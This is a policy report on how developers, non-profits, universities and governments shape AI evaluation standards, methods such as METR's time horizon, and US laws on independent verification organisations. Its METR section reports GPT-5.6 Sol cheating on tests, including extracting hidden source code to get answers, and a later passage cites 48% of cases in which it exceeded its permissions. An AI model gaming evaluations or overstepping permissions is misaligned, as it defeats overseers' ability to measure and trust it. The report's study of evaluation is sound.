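The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but its preamble accepts either internal or independent external testing. The Code requires developers to test each model themselves and also to have qualified independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk. Evaluators qualify if they understand the risk they are testing for, have experience of testing models and can keep information secure.

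A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already met the Code's conditions for a safe reference model. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable.

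The rule on outside assessment became firmer during drafting. In the first draft, developers were to let outside experts assess risks where appropriate, which left much to the developers' judgement. By the third draft, developers had to obtain an outside assessment before release unless the model was sufficiently safe. The final version kept this duty and spelled out the exemptions. Under that version, developers are also to give some outside evaluators free access to models after release.

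Evaluators gained most from this, because a developer whose new model is clearly more capable than its last one now has to look for an evaluator. Companies that wanted outside testing to remain optional lost the main argument, but they still choose and pay the evaluator. The exemption for developers that search and find no qualified evaluator could also matter a good deal, because the field is small and a strict view of who is qualified would leave even fewer to choose from.

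Evaluators wanted these changes, but so did many others. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large technology companies, contributed to all four working groups. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, it welcomed the rule on external evaluations and wrote that the final Code reflected most of its recommendations. It also asked for more detail in future versions, including legal protection for evaluators. An organisation with close links to industry therefore sided with evaluators here, so the debate was not simply between companies and non-profits.

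### Standards that evaluators wrote themselves

Evaluators had asked for official standards for their own work before the Code existed. In early 2024, Apollo Research proposed that NIST write minimum reporting requirements for AI evaluations, similar to the guidelines medical researchers follow. It also wanted NIST and its international partners to agree on requirements for evaluators, and warned that without independent guidance the standard for evaluations could end up too low.

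Apollo Research belonged to NIST's consortium and planned to join four of its working groups. It explained its reasons in *Our work advancing scientific understanding to foster an effective international evaluation ecosystem*, where it called standardisation "an effective lever to steer national and international governance frameworks". An evaluator also stands to gain business if governments require independent evaluations.

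By the end of 2025, evaluators had written standards on both subjects without waiting for NIST. STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations, so far covers tests for chemical and biological risks. Its eight authors included people from SecureBio, METR, GovAI, UK AISI and Stanford, and they consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and frontier developers.

STREAM covers the main choices in a test and comes with a three-page template. In the virus example, the developer would explain in its report how the stand-in task relates to the danger, how testers built and graded it, and how hard they tried to get the model's best performance. The developer would also give the model's and comparison group's scores and explain how it interpreted the result. The standard doesn't set a score that counts as too high. A developer could follow it in full and still release a dangerous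 model, but outsiders would find it easier to see the mistake.

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators that includes METR. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence from the developer, its access to the model, and openness about the work. Like STREAM, it covers how an evaluation should be done but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

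Both standards are voluntary. METR's report mentions that its staff contributed to them but names no developer that had adopted either by November 2025. The evaluators who wrote them had more freedom than they would have had on a formal committee, where companies could have outvoted them, but the standards lack the authority of a formal process. If a law or an official code later cites STREAM or AEF-1, evaluators will have written the rule almost alone, which Microsoft's employee could not do with ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe.

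### GovAI's advice to NIST

In July 2024, NIST issued draft guidance on managing the risk that people deliberately misuse powerful AI models. GovAI's researchers and others commented, and NIST issued a second draft in January 2025. This makes it possible, as it rarely is, to compare a proposal with the text before and after it.

The clearest change concerns thresholds. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), NIST asked developers to define a risk threshold for each way someone might misuse a model. A risk threshold combines the probability of harm with its severity. Schuett and colleagues objected that estimates of such risks were too unreliable to use in deciding whether to release a model. They suggested using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which testers can check more reliably.

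In NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the same practice is for developers to match expected capabilities to suitable safeguards. NIST followed half of the advice by moving from risk to capabilities, but it doesn't ask for a threshold of either kind, so a developer could carry out the practice without naming a level in advance.

The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry non-profit that frontier developers support, commented on the same draft. The table compares some of what each side wanted with what changed.

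| Request | From | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Use capability thresholds to decide on release | Schuett and colleagues | Capabilities matched to safeguards, without a threshold in that practice |
| Recommend a safety framework as agreed in Seoul | Schuett and colleagues | An "organizational plan", with no mention of Seoul in that practice |
| Recommend a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough | Schuett and colleagues | Developers give evidence that their safeguards are adequate, but need not build a full case |
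| Expect more of developers that train models with over 10²⁶ operations | Schuett and colleagues | Practices may vary with a developer's size and resources |
| Mention physical as well as digital security | Schuett and colleagues | Added |
| Say more about companies that adapt models or supply computing power | Schuett and colleagues | Added, with advice for six other groups |
| Use the term "marginal risk" | Frontier Model Forum | Added |
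| Warn that publishing test details can be dangerous | Frontier Model Forum | Developers may limit what they share if details are sensitive |
| Distinguish a model from the system built around it | Frontier Model Forum | Advice to test at both levels |

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do, for example with a search engine. The first draft already told developers to make this comparison, so the Forum only got the term adopted. Its other successes were also modest clarifications. Schuett and colleagues made more than 30 recommendations, some of which would have added new duties.

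The Forum, an industry body, therefore got a larger share of what it asked for, but it had asked for less. The most ambitious proposals from GovAI's researchers reached the second draft only in weaker forms. However, if GovAI's proposals caused the move away from risk thresholds, they may have changed the guidance more than all of the Forum's clarifications did.

### When two texts share a source

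Matching wording doesn't prove that NIST took anything from either submission. Schuett and colleagues had taken the point about physical security from a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, and NIST could have read the same code. When the Forum asked for "marginal risk", it cited a report from another Commerce Department agency, and that report had already defined the term.

Other commenters saw their own influence in the same draft. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy welcomed the new advice for the whole supply chain and several changes that matched its earlier feedback.

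The government's instructions also changed between the two drafts. In October 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum telling the American institute to issue guidance on testing and managing AI risks. NIST cites the memorandum in the second draft as one of the document's legal bases. Some revisions may have come from the memorandum rather than from comments.

The threshold change would be better evidence of GovAI's influence if frontier developers had opposed it, but the Forum didn't ask NIST to keep risk thresholds.

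The second draft had little time to take effect, because NIST issued it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the executive order it cited.

### Whose methods the international network adopted

NIST's later guidance on automated benchmarks spread more widely. In July 2026 the international network of government institutes (NAAIMES) completed its first document on good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the document is for outside evaluators and others who assess models for governments and businesses.

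The guidance covers the stages of an evaluation, from choosing its purpose to fixing errors. Evaluators should first define what they want to measure, then choose an existing test that measures it, and check a sample of automated grades against human judgement. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

The guidance's most specific advice is on elicitation. Evaluators who keep adjusting their prompts until a model scores well may end up with prompts that work only on the questions they used. The guidance therefore suggests setting aside two to five questions for exploration, using 70 to 80% of the total to adjust the prompts, and keeping 20 to 30% for the final score.

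The split makes the final score less precise. Suppose a test has 200 questions, evaluators keep 50 for the final score, and the model answers half of them correctly. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points with all 200. The network offers the percentages only as a starting point, since the number of questions usually matters more than the percentage.

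This advice comes mainly from governments. The main text cites NIST's draft about ten times and takes its three design principles from there: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The method of splitting questions comes from UK AISI. The guidance uses UK AISI's term "capability elicitation" where NIST had written "performance optimisation".

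The main text mentions METR and RAND once each. It recommends METR's protocol for testing AI agents and RAND's suggestions for uplift studies, but both kinds of test are outside the document's scope. It cites several university papers in the same way. Non-profits and universities seem to have had little influence on the core of the guidance, at least through their published work, though they may have more when the network turns to agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next guidance.

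The network began with automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run them first. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but the guidance warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score. The network left tests of what a model tends to do, which are Apollo's speciality, for later.

Ideas are easier to trace through citations than through similar wording, but citations can omit an earlier source. NIST based its draft partly on its experience evaluating models with leading American AI organisations. Developers could therefore have shaped those methods long before the network adopted them, but anyone counting citations would credit only NIST.

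The public comments on NIST's draft might settle some of this, but NIST's AI centre does not plan to publish them. A researcher would have to request them under freedom of information law or rely on those that commenters published themselves.

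## Which evaluation methods developers and governments took up

Developers and government institutes take many of their tests and tools from other organisations, so another way to look for influence is to see whose tests and tools they use. The evidence is mostly in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and in the government institutes' own reports.

This section covers six selected methods with different origins: METR's time horizon, UK AISI's Inspect software, SecureBio's virology test, the university projects GPQA and HELM, and SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI made from a university benchmark. All six are well known, so they can't show how often tests from each kind of organisation fail to spread.

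### How the time horizon works

METR's time horizon rates an AI model by how long human experts need for the tasks that the model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when leading models had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning they were likely to succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert that long. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

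METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects automatically scorable tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

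Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the model's successes against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time an expert needs, P(*t*) is the model's predicted chance of success, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 1/2, so *H* is the 50% time horizon.

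Suppose a model makes nine attempts at tasks of each of four lengths (the numbers are invented).

| Time an expert needs | Successes in 9 attempts | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 11% | 1 to 8 |

The odds of success fall to a quarter each time the task gets four times longer, so *k* is 1. The odds are even at 2 hours, midway between 1 hour and 4 hours on a logarithmic scale, so the model's 50% time horizon is 2 hours. An 80% chance of success requires odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at 30 minutes.

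Real models show a similar gap. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). The lower figure is more useful to someone who needs reliable work. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

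### From one hour to a working week

In January 2026 METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes this change and provides the first three estimates in the table. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from METR (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
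|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The intervals widen because METR has few tasks hard enough for recent models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because the model can already do almost everything in the test. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

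Cheating made the problem worse. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gives the 11.3-hour horizon in the table. Counting them as successes raises the horizon above 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

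The top of the curve depends on only a few long tasks, so small changes matter. In the invented example, if reviewers decide that the single success at 16 hours came from cheating, refitting the curve lowers the horizon from 2 hours to about 1 hour 42 minutes, although only one of 36 runs has changed.

METR published a new version of the measure on 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's first estimate, which covered 2019 to 2025. The faster pace is plausible because the leading models went from 50 minutes to 40 hours, between five and six doublings, in about a year and a half.

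Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) made METR's announcement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The models also showed weaknesses on the new tasks. When asked to design AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

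### What critics dispute

Most criticism concerns the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that they are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. In follow-up work, it found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. METR's main defence is that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels. This is better evidence for the trend than for any particular number of hours.

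In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so OpenAI's figure would reach the extrapolated level in about 18 months if it also doubled every 3.6 months. But Naam found that it had grown far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

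Naam was partly criticizing how other people used the measure. The extrapolations convert scores on a broad index of benchmarks into METR-style horizons that METR had not measured. His comparison is a good reason not to use the chart to predict when AI will take over a job, but it is weaker evidence against using the horizon to compare models on the same tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, its time horizon estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considered the new set better but acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

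Another complaint is that the horizon may understate what models can do, because people also fail at long tasks. METR calculates human times only from successful attempts but counts a model's failures against it. According to a comment on a LessWrong post titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate already fell about as gradually with task length as that of METR's human testers. If both rates fall equally fast, a model that starts level with people never falls behind them, and a horizon measured against human performance could be enormous. The absurd figure in the title is useful mainly as a warning about how the horizon is defined.

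### Who uses the time horizon

The measure was soon well known outside METR. Transformer quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said it was how many people first encountered the argument that AI will matter greatly. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) opens by describing a tech world that seems to follow each update of the graph closely.

METR used the measure in its own risk assessments of developers' models. In 2025 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This result was in line with the existing trend, and METR cited it in concluding that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

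Government institutes have applied the idea to other subjects. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI estimated how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was growing, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the institute also estimated a 30-minute horizon for GPT-6 Astra on mathematics, without letting the model write out its reasoning first. The paper's own rough estimate, on a wider set of tasks, was 15 to 40 minutes. UK AISI adopted METR's unit of measurement but chose its own tasks, so METR influenced how the institute expresses results more than what it tests.

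Fox, a core writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, calls the METR chart a key reference for that report in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Bengio and colleagues tell policymakers that AI agents can now reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Half an hour is close to GPT-5's 80% horizon and much shorter than its 50% horizon, so it better reflects what the best models could do dependably than what they occasionally achieved.

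By this time, METR had ties to both governments and developers. According to METR, it belongs to NIST's consortium and California's Cybersecurity Task Force, works with UK AISI and gives the EU's AI Office technical help. Developers have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. These ties may have helped the measure reach officials, but very few other members of NIST's consortium produced anything as widely known.

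METR continued to assess models after the time horizon stopped being its main evidence, and Anthropic evidently still wanted its judgement. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. For the Mythos 5.1 system card in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, but also ran a few tests of its own.

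### Inspect and the evaluator that switched to it

Inspect is UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. An evaluator supplies the tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a way to score the answers, and Inspect runs the model and records what happens. Other organisations have contributed ready-made versions of many public benchmarks, including GPQA, so a new evaluator can start with very little programming.

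METR, a non-profit evaluator, developed its own software, Vivaria, in 2023. In January 2026 it moved its time horizon tests from Vivaria to Inspect, a government institute's tool, which METR described as widely adopted.

Switching from Vivaria to Inspect let METR check whether the software affects results. On the original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Two of the five models, o3 and GPT-4o, did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because they were somewhat sensitive to differences in prompts and tools. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared got almost the same results in both.

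Better measurements are therefore unlikely to explain METR's switch to Inspect. With a shared tool, METR no longer has to maintain all of its own software, and others can repeat its tests more easily. METR and UK AISI were also partners, but Inspect is free to anyone, and the research group Epoch AI uses it too.

In 2026, METR released Hawk, a free platform it built around Inspect for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud. METR reports that Hawk's users include at least one government unit.

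Software has less influence over a standard than a test does, because an evaluator can use Inspect to run almost any test and apply any threshold. But default settings still matter if evaluators leave them unchanged, and the results for o3 suggest that the setup can shift a score by more than 15%.

### SecureBio's virology test

SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, many of them with images. Virologists who could search the web averaged 22% on questions matched to their expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

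Developers started using SecureBio's questions almost immediately. OpenAI used a set of them in its April 2025 system card for o3, Anthropic used the virology test for Claude 4 in May, and xAI reported a score for Grok 4 in August. The test gave these companies a way to measure practical knowledge that is hard to find in books, while most biology benchmarks measured textbook knowledge.

The dates help to distinguish the effect of SecureBio's government ties from that of its skill. Its role in the EU consortium became public only in 2026, so the European contract can't have caused the test's uptake in 2025. More likely, companies' use of the test helped SecureBio win that contract. The American contract could have come before the uptake.

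SecureBio keeps most of the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but shares them with developers for testing. A university group therefore can't simply download the test to check a company's score, though a high score is more credible than it would be on a public test. A high score still doesn't show that a model would help an amateur make a virus, because the test doesn't involve amateurs or laboratory work.

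### Two university benchmarks with different fates

University benchmarks can spread without ties to government, as GPQA did. David Rein and colleagues, most of them at New York University, published it in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that a web search would be of little help. Experts in the relevant subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, after spending more than half an hour per question with the web available. Guessing would give 25%.

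OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported scores on GPQA, a university-developed test, for major models in 2025. The first *International AI Safety Report*, an official publication from January 2025, used the test to illustrate recent progress. CAISI, a government institute, included it when evaluating models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September.

GPQA had links to companies, since some of the people who wrote it worked at Anthropic or Cohere. Rein moved to METR and led work on the software tasks that supply most of the data for METR's time horizon measure. His career makes it hard to separate university work from non-profit work, but he joined METR after publishing GPQA.

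GPQA was also convenient. A developer can download it, score it automatically and quickly, and get a single percentage. In the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Wei (2025) described how RAND researchers rank evaluations by realism and cost. Multiple-choice benchmarks such as GPQA rank lowest, followed by free-response questions and then long, multi-step tasks, a format RAND took from UK AISI. Uplift studies are the most realistic and the most expensive.

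Wei advised evaluators to choose capabilities that officials care about and can act on, and to connect each score to a model of the risk. GPQA meets neither criterion, since a minister can't decide what to do from a good score in chemistry. It still spread, mainly as a measure of general progress. By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90% on its strictest subset, which left little room to show further improvement.

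HELM, from Stanford University, was designed to compare models under the same conditions and on more than accuracy. Developers had often tested their models on quite different tasks, so nobody could compare them properly. The first version, released in November 2022, tested 30 models in 42 scenarios and used up to seven kinds of measurement, including fairness, toxicity and efficiency.

HELM is free and carefully documented, but developers seem to have adopted it much less than GPQA. At a launch, a company can choose a few tests on which its model does well, whereas HELM also shows where the model does badly. Stanford can publish its comparisons without the companies' help, and in 2025 it included GPQA in a new HELM leaderboard. Neither project had a notable tie to government when it appeared, so government ties can't explain why only GPQA became a routine part of product launches.

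### Tests that companies make

OpenAI's most widely used contribution to evaluation, SWE-bench Verified, is based on a university benchmark. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere released SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in public software. OpenAI found that some of the problems were unclear or unfairly scored, so it hired programmers to check them. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that had passed this check. Anthropic and Google reported scores on this version in 2025, and CAISI used it in the DeepSeek evaluation.

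Competitors probably adopted the test because it was free and well known, and because the original university team had worked on the new version, rather than out of regard for OpenAI. But OpenAI decided which problems were fair, and everyone who used the test accepted that decision. A company therefore had as much influence over this common measure of programming ability as any evaluator with government ties.

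Other organizations have mostly not adopted OpenAI's newer tests. After the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. If there were 50 cases, a model that exceeds its permissions 6% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of scoring zero. Outsiders also can't tell whether the cases were hard enough for the new model.

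In the same announcement, OpenAI cited Mind2Web, an outside benchmark that began at Ohio State University. Mind2Web tests whether a model can complete tasks on websites, but OpenAI used it to report that Astra finished such tasks 1.9 times faster. A benchmark's makers have little control over which results companies advertise.

### NIST's blind tests

In July 2026 NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a public alternative to these privately run tests. Outside organisations give NIST data that nobody else can see, along with a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them in an isolated environment. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a leaderboard.

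Like SecureBio's virology test, AITE keeps its material out of models' training data. But developers often run the virology test themselves and decide whether to publish the score. Under AITE, a government agency that doesn't sell models would do both.

NIST's AI evaluation programme is very small so far. It started with results from one model on three tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the tests' subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety, and all three ask models to analyse images. None tests whether a model could help with an attack or escape human control. NIST wants to reach hundreds of tests over four phases but has set no dates.

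Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) also reports that participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can stay away. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, but in the early phases it will choose data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact they might have. This lets NIST decide what the leaderboard measures. A university group with good unpublished data could get a test into official use this way, without a contract or a seat on a panel.

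CAISI, another part of NIST, may have more leverage because it is working with the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, on ways to test AI systems before agencies use them. The work supports USAi, the GSA's AI platform for federal staff. Companies would probably take a test that affected their sales to the government more seriously than a leaderboard, which they can ignore with little consequence.

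### Why some methods spread

The table sets the six methods against the most likely explanations. "Ties" means known ties to government when the method first appeared.

| Method | Ties | Free to download | One headline number | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Yes | Partly, since many tasks are private | Yes | Wide in public debate, some in official reports and risk assessments |
| Inspect | Made by a government institute | Yes | No | Wide among evaluators |
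| Virology test | Unclear | No | Yes | Several developers |
| GPQA | None known | Yes | Yes | Most large developers, and CAISI |
| HELM | None known | Yes | No | Mainly Stanford's own leaderboards |
| SWE-bench Verified | None needed, since a developer made it | Yes | Yes | Most large developers, and CAISI |

GPQA and SWE-bench Verified spread widely even though their makers had no special ties to government. This is the strongest evidence so far that such ties don't decide which methods people adopt. Being free isn't enough either, since HELM and Vivaria were both free but did not spread as widely.

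A single number that people grasp quickly seems to help a great deal in getting a method adopted. "A working week" and "better than 94% of virologists" need much less explanation than a table with seven kinds of measurement. Inspect is the exception, but its users are engineers who want a convenient tool, not officials who want a result.

Early access to models, which the companies control, helps an evaluator have results ready when a model comes out. But it can't be essential for an evaluation to be well known, because METR's time-horizon chart remained the best known in the field even though METR's website listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

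The effect of quality on adoption is harder to assess. GPQA and the virology test both had unusually good comparisons with human experts, which probably helped their adoption. But interest in METR's time horizon continued after METR said the measure's highest values were unreliable, so people may keep using a familiar number even when its makers trust it less.

Six cases are too few to distinguish between five explanations, especially when several apply to the same method. A fairer study would list every AI evaluation published in a set period, such as the first half of 2025, record its makers' ties at release, and count how many system cards and government reports used it over the next year. The list would include tests from well-connected institutes that nobody adopted.

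Despite uptake by developers and institutes, none of these six is in the main laws and codes. The EU's Code of Practice mentions kinds of evaluation, such as question sets and uplift studies, but doesn't require a particular benchmark. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let developers choose their tests, so a developer could comply with either without using any of the six.

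## What US laws say about who may evaluate AI

American lawmakers have mostly avoided naming particular tests in statutes, but in 2026 several tried to decide who may carry out the tests. Their usual model is the independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside evaluator that a public authority licenses or designates. Such a law could give an evaluator more influence than a law that names its benchmark, because a licensed evaluator may be free to choose the benchmark, the comparison group and the threshold.

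Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) surveyed these measures in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, and the table's entries for Connecticut and Ohio follow their survey.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must developers use an evaluator? | Who designates evaluators | Independence test | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
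| California SB 813 | Law | No | Government Operations Agency | Independent of the company under assessment | Methods the evaluator proposes |
| California AB 1405 | Law | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Same agency, through a registry | No interest likely to impair objectivity | Rules on auditors' conduct |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Nobody; the developer hires one | Financially independent | "Generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices |
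| Connecticut pilot | Law | No | Department of Consumer Protection | Unclear | State risk standards |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | Attorney General | Independent of the AI industry | Risks and methods the evaluator chooses |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | CAISI | Conflict-of-interest rules from CAISI | CAISI's standards of practice |
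| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not law, and since revised | Yes, twice a year for the largest | Commerce Department | Independent of the AI industry | Methods the evaluator proposes and officials approve |

Connecticut has the only enacted measure in which the state sets the risk standards that evaluators apply. Up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) can join its pilot, and a company they verify can use the verification as some supporting evidence in civil cases. (Kalkar and colleagues cite the law as HB 5222, while TechNet, a technology trade association, calls it SB 5.) Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, only has a state commission study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful.

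### California lets evaluators propose their own methods

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of SB 813, which gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write application rules and criteria for IVOs. That deadline applies to the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues treat 2028 as the deadline for IVOs to obtain designation. An applicant must show its qualifications and list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency must then consider the applicant's expertise, staff and conflicts of interest.

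In the virus example, an IVO could propose the stand-in task, the comparison group and perhaps the threshold. The state would mainly decide whether the IVO seemed competent to choose them. The EU's contractors can make similar choices, but they work for the regulator. A Californian IVO can take its fee from the company it assesses, provided the fee is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result.

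SB 813 gives non-profit evaluators no formal advantage, since individuals, partnerships, universities and corporations can also apply. The agency must set up working groups on standards and procedures that include experts in AI safety and engineers from competing AI companies. It consults academic institutions only "as appropriate", so universities have no guaranteed place unless their staff join as safety experts.

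No company has to hire an IVO. The main legal incentive to do so is that an audit under an identified standard is relevant, though not decisive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, expects stronger rules to follow and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, the agency's criteria for the voluntary scheme could later determine who gets to carry out compulsory audits.

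AB 1405 covers auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered from January 2029. SB 813 uses that term for checks on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 defines the term the same way, an evaluator that only measures what models can do may not have to register.

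Legislators loosened AB 1405's rules on changing jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bans job negotiations only during the audit, and it also bans any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity. Under the earlier version, someone who had just left Anthropic for METR might have had to wait a year before auditing Anthropic. Licensed accountants, who already answer to a state board, are exempt from some of the new requirements if they meet certain conditions, so accounting firms may find it easier to register than small AI evaluators.

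### What Fathom gained and lost

Fathom, an American non-profit that promotes the IVO model, sponsored SB 813. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, which is unusually direct evidence of how a proposal reached legislators. But the bill changed a great deal before it passed.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the bill's successive versions. The 2025 version would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators then dropped this presumption and put independent verification organizations (IVOs) under a new state commission.

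*SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the commission as it stood in July. Its seven members would have written minimum standards and more demanding "advanced" ones for evaluators to apply. Two seats were for AI businesses, and one each was for an academic, an accountant, civil society, workers and the Attorney General. No seat was reserved for an AI evaluator. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI.

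On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and the state standards from the bill. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and the accounting firm EY, welcomed these changes the next day but still opposed the bill. It wanted California to rely on international standards and pointed to SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. That would have moved the decisions to a body where companies already hold many of the important posts.

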